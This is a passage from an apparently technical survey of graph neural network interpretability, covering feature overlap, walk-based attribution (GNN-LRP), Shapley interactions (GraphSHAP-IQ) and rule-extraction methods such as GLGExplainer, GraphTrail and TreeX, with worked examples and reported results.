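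Some networks also leave part of their width unused. In certain runs, the pooled vectors occupied fewer dimensions than there were learned features, so features had to share directions, yet accuracy stayed high. One cause is the last ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. If a neuron is negative on every graph before this step, its dimension is lost. A leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to 0, made this much less common.

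The training objective can also keep a network using too few dimensions. The directions for three classes can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with cosines of −0.5, so that evidence for one class counts against the others. Turning one direction towards an unused third dimension brings its cosines with the other two closer to 0. This increases the loss at first, so training tends to reverse the change.

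### Triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons

The CONJUNCTION dataset is similar to the triangle-and-hexagon example but has two labels. A graph has label A if it contains a triangle and a hexagon, and label B if it contains a square and a pentagon. The rings share no nodes, random bridges connect them, and the number of copies of each ring varies. Each node's only input feature is its degree.

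Pertl and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons, using 250 seeds per architecture. They followed pooling with a ReLU and a linear readout. They probed for each ring type at the node level (e.g. "inside a triangle") and at the graph level (e.g. "contains a triangle"). The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least one pair of ring types, or every pair, had directions with an absolute cosine above 0.9. Such directions are within 26 degrees of parallel or opposite, which almost never happens by chance in 16 dimensions.

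| Network | Pooling | Node level, some pair | Node level, all pairs | Graph level, some pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8 | 15.1 | 44.9 |
| GCN | max | 78.8 | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| GIN | mean | 44.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GIN | max | 41.2 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| GAT | mean | 64.1 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GAT | max | 63.0 | 0.7 | 12.2 |

At the graph level, no run had all pairs above 0.9. The differences between architectures are consistent with how they handle neighbours. A GCN takes a kind of average of the neighbours' vectors, which smooths out differences between nodes, while a GIN adds the vectors up and passes the total through a small neural network that can separate them again.

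Pertl and colleagues argue that max pooling reduces sharing because it can't represent a conjunction on a single neuron. If a triangle and a hexagon both push the same neuron to 1, the maximum is 1 whether the graph contains one or both. The results for GCNs support this. With about 250 runs per row, the node-level differences for GIN and GAT are small enough to be chance. But at the graph level, the share of runs with an overlapping pair rises under max pooling for both. The rise for GIN, from 1.1% to 9.2%, is too large to dismiss as noise, while the rise for GAT could be noise.

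At the node level, rings of similar size shared directions, most often triangle with square and pentagon with hexagon. Pertl and colleagues explain that detectors for different rings have to reuse the same short walks, because a GNN with three layers, if one ignores the nonlinear steps, combines information that arrives by walks of up to three steps. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* also links the node vectors of some standard GNNs to walks of specific lengths. Shared walks make the overlap unsurprising but don't fully explain it, because a walk around a square, pentagon or hexagon takes more than three steps.

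### How overlapping features can still form an "and"

High accuracy was possible despite this overlap because the readout can separate features whose directions differ only slightly. Suppose each triangle adds (1, 0) to the pooled vector and each square adds (0.95, 0.31), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.95. With t triangles and s squares, the vector is (t + 0.95s, 0.31s). The readout can recover s by dividing the second number by 0.31, then get t by subtracting 0.95s from the first. Dividing by 0.31 also multiplies any noise in the second number by about three.

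After mean pooling in GINs, the average cosines no longer follow ring size. The triangle direction aligns with the hexagon direction, and the square direction opposes the pentagon direction. Each pair determines one label, and both labels are conjunctions, so features combined by the same kind of rule can have either aligned or opposed directions.

Simple formulas show how this can happen. The "and" score from the triangle-and-hexagon example, ReLU(t + h − 1), adds the two features on one neuron. Here the shared direction is part of the computation, and separating the features would break it. If s and p are the numbers of squares and pentagons, the formula

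s − ReLU(s − p)

gives the smaller of the two numbers, which is positive only if both rings are present. For three squares and no pentagon it is 3 − 3 = 0, and for three squares and two pentagons it is 3 − 1 = 2. This formula puts the two features on one neuron with opposite signs. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the graph-level arrangement helps to reject graphs with only one of the required rings, as the subtraction does here. Their measurements describe the geometry, though, and more than one computation would fit it.

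### Sharper pooling and single neurons

Pooling also affects whether features line up with neurons, which matters for labeling individual neurons. With mean pooling, applying the same rotation to every node vector just rotates the pooled vector, so pooling doesn't favor features that lie along single coordinates. Max pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, so it can favor those features.

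Pertl and colleagues tested this on PAIRWISE with a formula that moves gradually from the mean to the maximum. For positive values, it raises each value to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. In training, each node's value receives an update proportional to its (p − 1)-th power, so with p = 4, a value twice as large gets an update eight times as large. Coordinates that are already large therefore grow more, and features gradually move towards the axes.

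Raising p in the pooling step made graph-level features line up better with neurons. Raising p in the last round of message passing reliably reduced the number of node-level features per axis. Raising p in the pooling step also reduced that number, but only in wide networks, because narrow ones had too few dimensions regardless of the pooling.

### What a direction leaves open

A feature's direction at one layer is not enough to identify its role in the decision. At the node level of the CONJUNCTION networks, the triangle's direction is often similar to the square's, although the two shapes belong to different labels. After pooling in the GINs, the triangle's direction is more similar to that of the hexagon, which is paired with it in label A. But shapes paired in a conjunction can also have opposite directions after pooling, as the square and the pentagon do.

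Overlap also complicates ablation. In the example with a cosine of 0.95, removing the triangle direction from every vector would shrink the square vector to less than a third of its original length. Predictions of label B would probably get worse, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses triangles to recognise "square and pentagon". Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures by rewriting vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

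Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only to save space from features that share them because they are related, as the days of the week are through their order. When features are related, the angles between them carry information that a list of separate directions leaves out, so complete separation isn't always desirable. The features for triangles and squares might overlap for either reason.

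A probe direction is also ambiguous because the direction that best reads a feature off the vector may differ from the direction in which the feature moves the vector. In the same example, a square moves the vector by (0.95, 0.31), but the direction that best detects squares regardless of triangles is (0, 1). Comparing vectors before and after an edit to the input, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues did with functional groups, measures the movement directly.

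All these results come from small synthetic datasets and networks with two or three layers, so they may not carry over to a large GNN trained on real molecules. Pertl and colleagues also chose the features in advance, and the networks may use different ones. For example, every CONJUNCTION graph contains either exactly two ring types or all four, so a graph with no squares or pentagons always has label A. A network could use their absence as evidence for label A without checking for both a triangle and a hexagon.

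The "ring detectors" may not detect rings directly either. Plain message passing can't distinguish the nodes of one isolated ring from those of another, so the networks must infer ring sizes from where the bridges attach. In a ring with one bridge, a walk around the ring returns to the bridge every three steps if the ring is a triangle and every six if it is a hexagon. The networks' features might be closer to "a bridge three steps away" than to "inside a triangle", and a probe for triangles would detect either.

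## Splitting a prediction into walks and interactions

Several methods estimate how much each part of a particular graph contributed to the output, which can't be determined from a feature's direction inside the network. They divide the output into shares that add up to it, at least approximately. Some methods assign the shares to the routes along which information travelled, and others assign them to nodes or groups of nodes. Many different divisions have the same total, so a correct total does not show that the individual shares are correct.

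### Walks through the layers

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which assigns every walk a share of the prediction. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer, in which each node is either the same as the previous one or a neighbour of it. A walk can stay at the same node from one layer to the next because many GNNs add a node's own vector to the messages it receives, as if the node had an edge to itself (a self-loop).

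A two-layer graph neural network on a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, with self-loops has 17 walks. At each layer, information at an end node can stay or move to the middle, and information at the middle node can stay or move to either end. This gives 5 walks from node 1, 7 from node 2 and 5 from node 3. Each extra layer multiplies the total by about 2.4, giving 41 walks with three layers and 99 with four.

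Suppose every node starts with the number 1, each node adds up the numbers it receives at each layer, and pooling takes the sum. The output is 17, and each walk contributes 1. Grouping the walks by their first node gives the three nodes 5, 7 and 5. Grouping them by the node they visit in the middle layer gives 4, 9 and 4. Both groupings add up to 17 but divide it differently, so a node's importance depends on the layer. Schnake and colleagues criticise earlier methods for covering only the input layer, and for not showing whether a node matters by itself or through its connections.

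Walks are a natural unit because the graph enters the computation at every layer. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the output is locally a sum of products, each containing one edge weight per layer. Each product corresponds to a walk and becomes zero if any edge in that walk is missing. Walks also preserve the order in which the layers use the edges. For example, GNN-LRP scores 1–2–1 and 2–1–2 separately, although they use the same connections.

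### The rule for passing the output back

GNN-LRP starts from the output and works backwards, using an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Suppose neuron k at node K has received some relevance, meaning a portion of the output. For a GCN, the fraction of it that goes to neuron j at node J in the layer below is

λ(J, K) · h(j) · v(j, k) / Σ λ(I, K) · h(i) · v(i, k),

where the sum runs over all neurons i of all nodes I that send messages to K. Here λ is the weight of the edge, h(j) is the activation of neuron j, and

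v(j, k) = w(j, k) + γ · max(0, w(j, k))

is the network's own weight w(j, k), increased if it is positive. Neuron j collects its fractions from all the neurons of node K, and the step repeats down to the input. Adding up the relevance of all the neurons at the walk's first node gives the walk's score.

The user chooses γ, and the choice matters whenever a neuron receives both positive and negative messages. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives +3 from one neighbour and −2 from another, so its value is 1.

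| γ | Share of the +3 message | Share of the −2 message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1. Larger values of γ make the scores less noisy, but they also shrink the evidence against the prediction. Nothing in the network determines the right value. For one of their networks, Schnake and colleagues set γ to 2 in the first layer and 1 in the second.

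With γ = 0 and no constants in the network, the method reduces to multiplying gradients by inputs. With constants, the two approaches can give different results. The "and" score from the triangle-and-hexagon example is ReLU(t + h − 1). When both motifs are present, gradient times input assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2, although the score is only 1. The LRP rule divides the score in proportion to the inputs, so each motif gets ½.

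The shares also depend on how the network computes its output, so two networks that give the same output on every graph can give different shares. The "or" score was 1 − ReLU(1 − t − h). On a graph with both motifs, this ReLU is 0, so no relevance flows back through it and both motifs get 0. The formula t + h − ReLU(t + h − 1) gives the same "or" score in all four cases, but on the graph with both motifs, the triangle and the hexagon each get +1 directly and −½ through the ReLU, for a total of ½. This dependence can help someone studying mechanisms, but it means the shares reflect more than the input-output rule.

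### Testing the walks

Schnake and colleagues compared GNN-LRP with other methods by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order each explanation recommended and measuring how fast the output rose. On a GIN that classified synthetic graphs, GNN-LRP averaged 3.92, GNNExplainer 3.81 and a random order 1.39. On VGG-16, an image classifier that they treated as a GNN on a grid, GNN-LRP scored 14.04 and the gradient version 12.03, which supports using γ in deep networks. GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP on a network that judges the sentiment of sentences (20.23 against 20.05), although Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP systematically the best method in their benchmark. GNN-LRP did better on that network in the reverse test, where the aim was to remove nodes without changing the output.

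Walk scores can be negative, which GNNExplainer's masks can't show. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) examined a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. For a node with more red neighbours, an edge to a blue neighbour counts against the prediction, while an edge to a grey one is irrelevant. GNNExplainer gave both edges scores of about 0. Its masks were almost identical to a much simpler explanation that marks every edge whose gradient is clearly positive (average cosine similarity 0.998).

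### Adding up walks and searching for the largest

A list of all walks is too long to read and, for deep networks, too long to compute. Two papers by overlapping teams address this problem. They first appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 and 2023 but only reached arXiv in May 2026.

The earlier one, *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* by Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), computes the score of a subgraph, the sum of the scores of all walks that stay inside it. In the three-node path, the subgraph of nodes 1 and 2 contains 8 walks, and node 3 alone contains 1. The other 8 walks cross between the two subgraphs and belong to neither. The two subgraph scores therefore don't generally add up to the score of the whole graph, and the difference shows how much of the output depends on the connection between them.

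Each neuron-level score is a product with one factor per step, so the algorithm can add up the walks' relevance without listing the walks. At each layer, it sums the relevance from all permitted next nodes before moving to the layer below. This gives exactly the same total as following every walk separately, but takes only one backward pass. For a five-node subgraph and a seven-layer GIN, the time fell from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds.

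Ignoring every walk that leaves the subgraph may be too strict. Xiong and colleagues also offer a version that counts only walks that visit the subgraph at least once, and multiplies a walk's score by α for each position outside it. With α = ½, nodes 1 and 2 in the example get 11.25 instead of 8. On synthetic graphs with random surroundings, values of α near 0 worked best for finding the planted motif. On molecules and sentences, other values sometimes worked better. The method outperformed the others in 6 of 8 comparisons when each method used its best α, but a user who can't measure performance in advance has no procedure for choosing α.

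The later paper, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* by Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), looks for the walks with the highest scores. The search is easiest for walks through individual neurons, which specify a neuron as well as a node at each layer. Each walk's score is a product of factors, so the best way to continue from a given neuron does not depend on how the walk got there, and the algorithm stores only the best continuation for each neuron. This would not hold with negative factors, so the algorithm ranks walks by absolute value and goes down the list until it has enough positive ones. The search is exact, and its running time for the single best walk grows linearly with the number of layers.

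Searching for walks through whole nodes is harder because each one adds up many neuron-level walks. Suppose two partial walks meet at a node with two neurons, where the first walk has scores (3, 0) and the second has (0, 2). If the rest of the walk uses only the second neuron, the second partial walk is better, even though its total is lower. The approximate algorithm, AMP-ave, chooses the partial walk with the higher total, so it sometimes makes mistakes. In comparisons with exhaustive search, it was generally accurate for γ of at least 0.2 and inaccurate for γ = 0.

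The main test was a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, in which infection spread for four steps along random contacts. A four-layer GCN predicted who would be infected with an accuracy of 82.5%, close to the 83.1% achievable with full knowledge of the simulation. The top five walks for a person included the true chain of infection 94.22% of the time. Finding the best walk took 0.14 seconds, whereas scoring every walk would have taken an estimated 100 billion seconds or more. This is good evidence that the search finds useful explanations, although a network could predict infections well without tracing the true chain.

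The top positive walks also leave out evidence against the prediction. For the mutagenic molecule 1,4-naphthalenediamine, the ten best walks covered an NH₂ group and an aromatic ring. The full set of walks also included carbons that counted against mutagenicity.

He and colleagues claim that their algorithm finds the best node-level walk exactly, in about the same time as AMP-ave. This is surprising given the (3, 0) and (0, 2) problem, because a search that keeps one candidate per node can discard the best walk. In a similar infection task, their algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. This improvement may be real, but it does not show that the search is exact, because the true infection path need not be the walk with the highest score. They also used the equivalent of γ = 0, where AMP-ave was already known to be weak.

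### Splitting the forward computation

Two other methods follow the computation forwards. In *DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the user chooses a group of nodes, and the method splits every vector in the network into a target part, which comes from that group, and a background part, which comes from everything else. Feng and colleagues designed it partly to avoid deleting nodes, since deletion creates unnatural graphs on which a network may behave strangely.

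Message passing in a GCN handles the two parts separately, except at the constants and the ReLUs. DEGREE divides each constant in proportion to the sizes of the two parts. At a ReLU, the target part becomes ReLU(target), and the background gets the rest of the actual output. The split therefore depends on which part is the target. Suppose part A is 2 and part B is −1, so the output is 1. If A is the target, A gets 2 and B gets −1, but if B is the target, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

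DEGREE's scores can also hide an interaction, as the "and" score shows. With the triangle as the target, DEGREE divides the constant −1 equally and gives the triangle ½. The hexagon also gets ½ when it is the target, and the two together get 1. These scores make the motifs look additive, although the network gives a graph with only one of them a score of 0. In other cases DEGREE's scores are not additive. For one molecule, it scored an NO₂ group as moderately positive for mutagenicity and a carbon ring as negative, but the two together as strongly positive.

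DEGREE's explanations matched known motifs better than those of most other methods. On molecules labelled by mutagenicity, DEGREE scored 0.875 for ranking the relevant bonds above the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GNNExplainer scored 0.742. But the GCN being explained classified only 77% of the test molecules correctly, so it may not have relied on the bonds that chemists consider important.

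Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, multiply out the whole network into a sum of products and divide each product equally among its factors. In their example, one entry of the output is

10 · A₁₁ · A₁₂ · A₂₃ + 8 · A₁₁ · A₁₃ · A₃₃ + 11 · A₁₂ · A₂₁ · A₁₃,

where each A is 1 if an edge is present and 0 if not. All the edges are present, so the output is 29. The edge A₁₁ gets a third of 10 and a third of 8, which makes 6. Removing it would lower the output by 18, because both products need it. The equal split avoids counting the same 18 again for the other edges in those products.

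ReLUs complicate this because GOAt represents each one as a factor, equal to its output divided by its input, and gives this factor a share too. The method spreads that share equally over all the inputs that could have affected the ReLU. In a three-layer GCN with a small classifier on top, the main products have eight variable factors, four of which come from ReLUs. Half of each of these products is therefore distributed in this way, regardless of how much each input influenced the ReLU.

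Constants may also make some neurons active when all inputs are 0, so GOAt subtracts the shares due to this starting state. Despite the approximations, removing the edges that GOAt ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than removing the edges that other methods chose, on all three graph-classification datasets in the main comparison. He and colleagues point out that GOAt's products are the same neuron-level walks scored by the gradient version of GNN-LRP, so the methods differ more in how they divide the pieces than in how they break up the network.

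### Shapley values and interactions

None of these shares directly identifies the rule in the triangle-and-hexagon example. The two motifs can reach the readout along different walks, and a walk that covers only one of them can't show that the network needed both. The effects of removing each motif aren't shares of the score, because they don't add up to it. On a graph with both motifs, the "and" and "or" scores are both 1, but the effects add up to 2 for "and" and 0 for "or".

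The Shapley value, from game theory, fixes the total by averaging. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n features, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [f(T ∪ i) − f(T)] / (n · C(n − 1, |T|)), summed over all sets T without i,

where f(T) is the output with only the features in T present, |T| is the number of features in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. The values always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with nothing present.

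In the "and" network, the motif that arrives first changes nothing and the second raises the score by 1. Each motif comes second in one of the two orders, so each Shapley value is ½. In the "or" network, the first motif raises the score by 1 and the second changes nothing, so each value is again ½. The Shapley values therefore can't distinguish the two rules. The pairwise interaction can:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

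This is the effect of adding both features, minus the effects of adding each one alone.

| Score | Effect of removing each motif | Shapley value of each motif | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle and hexagon | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| triangle or hexagon | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| (t + h) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

A positive interaction means that the features add more to the prediction together than separately, and a negative one means that they partly duplicate each other. The last row shows a network that adds half a point per motif. Shapley values alone would give the same explanation for all three networks.

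With more features, each group can have its own interaction. A group's Möbius interaction is the network's output for that group minus the Möbius interactions of all smaller groups inside it, including the empty group. For "and", each single motif has an interaction of 0 and the pair has 1. For "or", each single motif has 1 and the pair has −1. The interactions of all the groups inside any set, including the set itself, add up exactly to the network's output for that set. Shapley values divide each group's Möbius interaction equally among its members, and GOAt divides a product the same way. GOAt's initial shares are Shapley values if its ReLU factors count as players in the game.

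The full list has 2ⁿ entries, so people usually report summaries for small groups, which can mislead. In the earlier synthetic dataset, a graph is positive if it contains exactly two of three motifs. For a graph with all three, the score is 0 and every Shapley value is 0. The interaction between two motifs is +1 when the third is absent and −2 when it is present. The standard pairwise index averages these to −½, so the motifs appear to duplicate each other. The Möbius interactions represent the rule correctly, with +1 for each pair and −3 for all three together.

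### Why small neighbourhoods make interactions computable

Directly calculating all interactions between atoms in a 30-atom molecule would require running the network 2³⁰ times, or about a billion. GraphSHAP-IQ, the method from *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025), needed only 7,693 runs for one such molecule, with no loss of accuracy. The network had correctly labelled the molecule as mutagenic, and the interactions highlighted its NO₂ groups.

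The saving comes from the limited reach of message passing, which carries information only one step per layer. Suppose a group contains an atom too far away to affect a given node. The outputs in the formula for the group's Möbius interaction can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether this atom is present. These two outputs are equal but enter the formula with opposite signs, so they cancel, and the group's interaction at that node is zero.

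If pooling and the output layer are linear, the final score is a weighted sum over the nodes, so the group has no interaction there either unless some node can reach all its members. On a path of 30 atoms with two layers, no node reaches more than five atoms, so the model only needs to be run on 432 sets of atoms, including the empty set. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, and a node that reaches 20 atoms requires about a million.

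Other work estimates interactions instead. According to Muschalik and colleagues, Bui and colleagues showed in 2024 that approximate pairwise interactions help find important subgraphs. The approximation treats the network as a black box and does not use the limited reach of its layers to compute exact values.

The linearity condition excludes readouts like the one in the triangle-and-hexagon example, which computes ReLU(t + h − 1) after pooling and can therefore combine motifs at opposite ends of a graph. Muschalik and colleagues confirm that interactions in networks with deeper readouts can extend beyond any one node's reach. But if the readout is linear and no node can reach both motifs, their interaction in the score must be 0.

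Such a network can still make an "and" decision, because the final choice of class applies a threshold. In the earlier example, the gap between the two class scores was t + h − 1.5. The interaction between t and h is 0 in that gap, but +1 in the decision when it is counted as 1 or 0. GraphSHAP-IQ explains the logit, so it would correctly find no interaction there, but this could mislead someone who wants to know when the predicted class changes.

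### What it means for a node to be absent

Every Shapley calculation needs a way to run the network without some of its inputs. GraphSHAP-IQ keeps the graph intact and replaces each absent atom's input vector with a baseline, the average input vector of all atoms in the molecule. Muschalik and colleagues prefer this to deleting atoms because GNNs often perform poorly on isolated fragments. But the average may represent something like an atom that is 70% carbon and 30% oxygen, which was not in the training data either.

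The choice can change the result completely, even in the three-node path, where every node starts with 1 and the full output is 17. Here, nodes 1 and 2 form one group and node 3 forms the other.

| Treatment of an absent node | Output with nodes 1 and 2 only | Output with node 3 only | Output with neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete it and its edges | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| replace its number with 0 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
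| replace its number with the average | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

Deleting nodes removes the 8 walks between the groups, which make up the whole interaction. Replacing a node's number with 0 leaves the edges in place, and since the network only adds, the groups do not interact. Replacing it with the average changes nothing because all the numbers are equal, so the interaction and every node's Shapley value are 0. The same would happen on any dataset with identical node inputs, such as BA-Shapes, even if the network depends entirely on the structure of the graph. GraphSHAP-IQ can work with other kinds of masking as long as distant changes still do not affect a node.

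### From input nodes to internal features

These experiments score nodes, edges or walks, whereas the triangle-and-hexagon calculation treats internal features as the players. One atom can contribute to several features, so a large share for a nitrogen atom does not show whether the network used it as part of an NO₂ group, as the neighbour of a ring, or both. Similarly, a positive interaction between a nitrogen and an oxygen could come from an NO₂ detector in the network or from a later layer that combines two separate features.

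Neuron-level walks come closest to internal features because they specify a neuron at every layer. But a neuron may not correspond to a single feature, which is also a weakness of the neuron names discussed earlier. The 2023 walk-search paper suggests combining its search with methods that look for concepts inside a network, but does not try it.

Researchers can also compute Shapley values and interactions for internal features directly, by switching the features on and off after pooling and recording the score. The limited reach of message passing does not reduce the number of subsets to test here, because a readout with a hidden layer can combine any pooled neuron with any other. Testing every subset of 64 neurons would take about 18 billion billion runs, while ten selected features would need only 1,024, and each run would involve just the readout. The researcher would have to choose the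 ten features and decide what value each one should have when absent.

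## Logical rules and formulas fitted to a network

A logical rule, such as "class A if concept 1 is present and concept 2 is not", describes how features combine across all graphs, whereas an interaction value describes how they combine in one prediction. A person can apply the rule without running the network. Methods that extract such rules from a trained GNN choose a set of concepts, record which ones occur in each graph, and search for a formula that gives the same labels as the network. A formula can match these labels well without describing how the network arrived at them, so high agreement alone does not show that the network uses the formula.

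### From local explanations to a formula

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, which starts by explaining each graph on its own. An existing tool, PGExplainer, weights every edge by its importance to the prediction, much as GNNExplainer does. GLGExplainer then drops the edges with low weights, leaving one or more separate pieces.

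A second GNN, trained for this purpose, then turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers. The method also learns a few prototypes, which are points in the same ten-dimensional space, and divides each piece among them according to distance. If d is the distance from a piece to a prototype, the prototype's share is proportional to

(d² + 1) / (d² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. A piece with d² = 0.1 for one prototype and d² = 2 for another gets values of about 11 and 1.5, or shares of 88% and 12%. The method rounds the largest share to 1 and the others to 0, so each piece belongs to exactly one prototype. Each prototype is a concept, and all that remains of a graph is a list of the concepts that occur in it.

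Finally, a small neural network learns to predict the GNN's label from this list. Its first layer yields a truth table, which translates directly into a formula. The prototypes and this logic network are trained together, so pieces that look different can end up in the same cluster because they are evidence for the same class.

Azzolin and colleagues created BAMultiShapes, the synthetic dataset described earlier, in which positive graphs contain exactly two of three motifs. One of the six concepts learned on this dataset was a mixture of pieces that each contained at least two motifs. The raw formula could therefore label a graph positive if this concept was present, which hides the conjunction inside the concept. Azzolin and colleagues wrote the concept as a conjunction again when they presented the formula.

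On held-out graphs, the logic network's predictions matched the GNN's 96% of the time on BAMultiShapes, 81% on Mutagenicity, and 85% on a new dataset of face-to-face contacts in a hospital, where the task was to distinguish doctors from nurses. Papers in this area call this agreement "fidelity". The formula for the mutagenic class of molecules reduced to only "contains a nitro group".

The most convincing evidence for the method is that the extracted formula reproduced the GNN's error of classifying graphs with all three motifs as positive. The GNN made this error on every such graph in the training set. A formula that merely described the dataset would have listed that combination as negative. A weighted sum with a threshold can express the learned rule, "at least two motifs", but not "exactly two", so the GNN may have been adding up evidence for each motif, although the formula can't confirm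 this.

### Computation trees as concepts

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, in *GRAPHTRAIL*, a paper from 2024, object that local explanations are a poor source of concepts because each one is computed without regard to the rest of the dataset. Their method takes its concepts from the way message passing works. The computation tree of a node has the node at its root, the node's neighbours one level down, their neighbours below them, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. Two nodes with the same tree always get the same final vector. With sum pooling, the vector of a graph G is therefore

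h(G) = Σ count(T, G) · h(T), summed over all trees T,

where h(T) is the vector that belongs to the tree. A dataset has at most as many different trees as it has nodes, whereas the number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of a graph.

GraphTrail finds the important trees by estimating their Shapley values. It leaves some trees out of the sum and measures how well the network still performs, using the network's own vectors and no new message passing. But it measures performance against the true labels, so a tree that causes errors will rank low even if it strongly affects the network's predictions.

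An evolutionary search then combines the highest-ranked trees with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". It starts from random formulas and repeatedly selects those that have few symbols and rarely differ from the network's predictions, then changes them or swaps parts between them. The final formulas matched the network's predictions on 87% of the test graphs in BAMultiShapes, 82% in MUTAG, and 72% in both Mutagenicity and NCI1, a set of molecules labelled by anticancer activity. When the trees were chosen at random instead of by rank, the formulas matched on only 54% to 68% of the test graphs.

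Formulas can agree perfectly with a network without explaining much about it. For a GAT trained on BAMultiShapes, the formulas matched the network's predictions on 100% of the graphs, but the GAT was right only half the time. It probably gave every graph the same label, which a formula that is always true would reproduce.

GraphTrail finally replaces each tree in the formula with a drawing of the most common neighbourhood that produces it. The drawing can mislead because different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree. For example, an isolated triangle and an isolated hexagon of identical nodes give the same tree, which is why plain message passing can't tell their nodes apart. A formula illustrated with triangles would agree with the network exactly as often as one illustrated with hexagons. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and see it as a choice between subgraphs that people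 can read and trees that match the computation. They also note that their formulas record only whether a concept occurs, not how often.

### Rules over hidden activations

*LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits a decision tree that predicts the network's label from the pooled vector of the last layer. Fitting the tree selects a few informative coordinates and a threshold for each. Applying the same thresholds to every node's vector gives each node a short string of zeros and ones. This string and a code for the shape of the node's neighbourhood together form a predicate, and a graph satisfies the predicate if at least one of its nodes matches.

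A second decision tree predicts the network's label from the predicates, and its branches are the rules. Other small trees translate predicates into conditions on the input, such as "exactly one oxygen in this position". In the paper's worked example, which uses five small graphs and a one-layer network, the resulting rule is "class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours".

Moving a threshold from the pooled vector to the nodes loses information. The worked example uses mean pooling and a threshold of 0.18. Suppose one graph has node values of 0.3, 0 and 0, and another has 0.2 at all three nodes. Both graphs contain a node above the threshold, but their means are 0.1 and 0.2, so only the second graph's mean is above it. The neighbourhood codes may make up for some of this loss.

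Geng and colleagues also build their table of predicates only from training graphs that the network classified correctly. This makes the rules cleaner, but it would leave out the kind of error that GLGExplainer revealed on graphs with three motifs.

The rules matched the network's predictions on 74% to 85% of graphs across five standard datasets. On a dataset of about 203,000 Reddit threads, the method finished in a little over an hour with 87% agreement, while GLGExplainer and GraphTrail did not finish within 12 hours.

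### Rebuilding the logits from rules

A rule that predicts only the label does not show how close the decision was. TreeX, from Lu and colleagues' paper on logit reconstruction, keeps the network's message-passing layers and final classifier fixed and replaces the pooling step between them with rules.

TreeX clusters the node vectors within each graph, then clusters the results across the training set. Each final cluster is a concept, with its centre as the concept's vector and one typical subgraph as its picture. For each class, a trainable logic model learns rules of the form "(A or B) and (C or not D)". TreeX then computes a vector for each rule from the vectors of its concepts, averaging over alternatives joined by "or" and adding up requirements joined by "and". A negated concept enters with a minus sign. The graph's new vector is

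Σ weight(r) · activation(r, G) · vector(r), summed over all rules r,

and the network's own classifier turns this vector into logits. Training adjusts the weights until these logits are as close as possible to the original ones.

The reconstruction is approximate. Its class probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on a simple two-motif dataset, about 20 points on BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity, and 24.5 points on NCI1. Predicted labels agreed more often, because a probability can be far off without crossing 50%.

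| Method | Source of the concepts | How it fits the rules | BAMultiShapes | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | pieces of the input graphs | logic network | 96 | 81 | not tested |
| GraphTrail | computation trees | evolutionary search | 87 | 72 | 72 |
| LogicXGNN | neighbourhood shapes and thresholded activations | decision tree | 83 | 81 | 74 |
| TreeX | clusters of node vectors | logic model, then weights fitted to the logits | 89 | 80 | 74 |

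The last three columns give the percentage of test graphs on which each method agreed with the network, as reported in the paper that introduced the method. Differences of a few points mean little because the methods were applied to different trained networks, LogicXGNN's score gives extra weight to the rarer class, and TreeX's result on Mutagenicity varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 8 points.

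Lu and colleagues also removed the most important rules one at a time. The logit of the predicted class fell and the other logits rose on average, so they conclude that the rules are functional units. But they measured the change in the reconstructed logits, which TreeX computes from those rules. The experiment shows which rules matter to TreeX but does not test the original network.

The minus signs raise a similar doubt. Suppose the concepts A and B have vectors a and b. On a graph with A and without B, the rule "A and not B" contributes a − b, whereas a network with sum pooling would add a and nothing for the missing B. TreeX can therefore get the right logits by a subtraction that the network never performs. Without negation in the rules, the average logit error rose from 1.23 to 6.68 on Mutagenicity and from 2.30 to 9.57 on NCI1. Lu and colleagues read this as evidence that absent concepts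 matter, but it might just mean that the reconstruction fits better when it can subtract.

### Whether the symbols stand for real subgraphs

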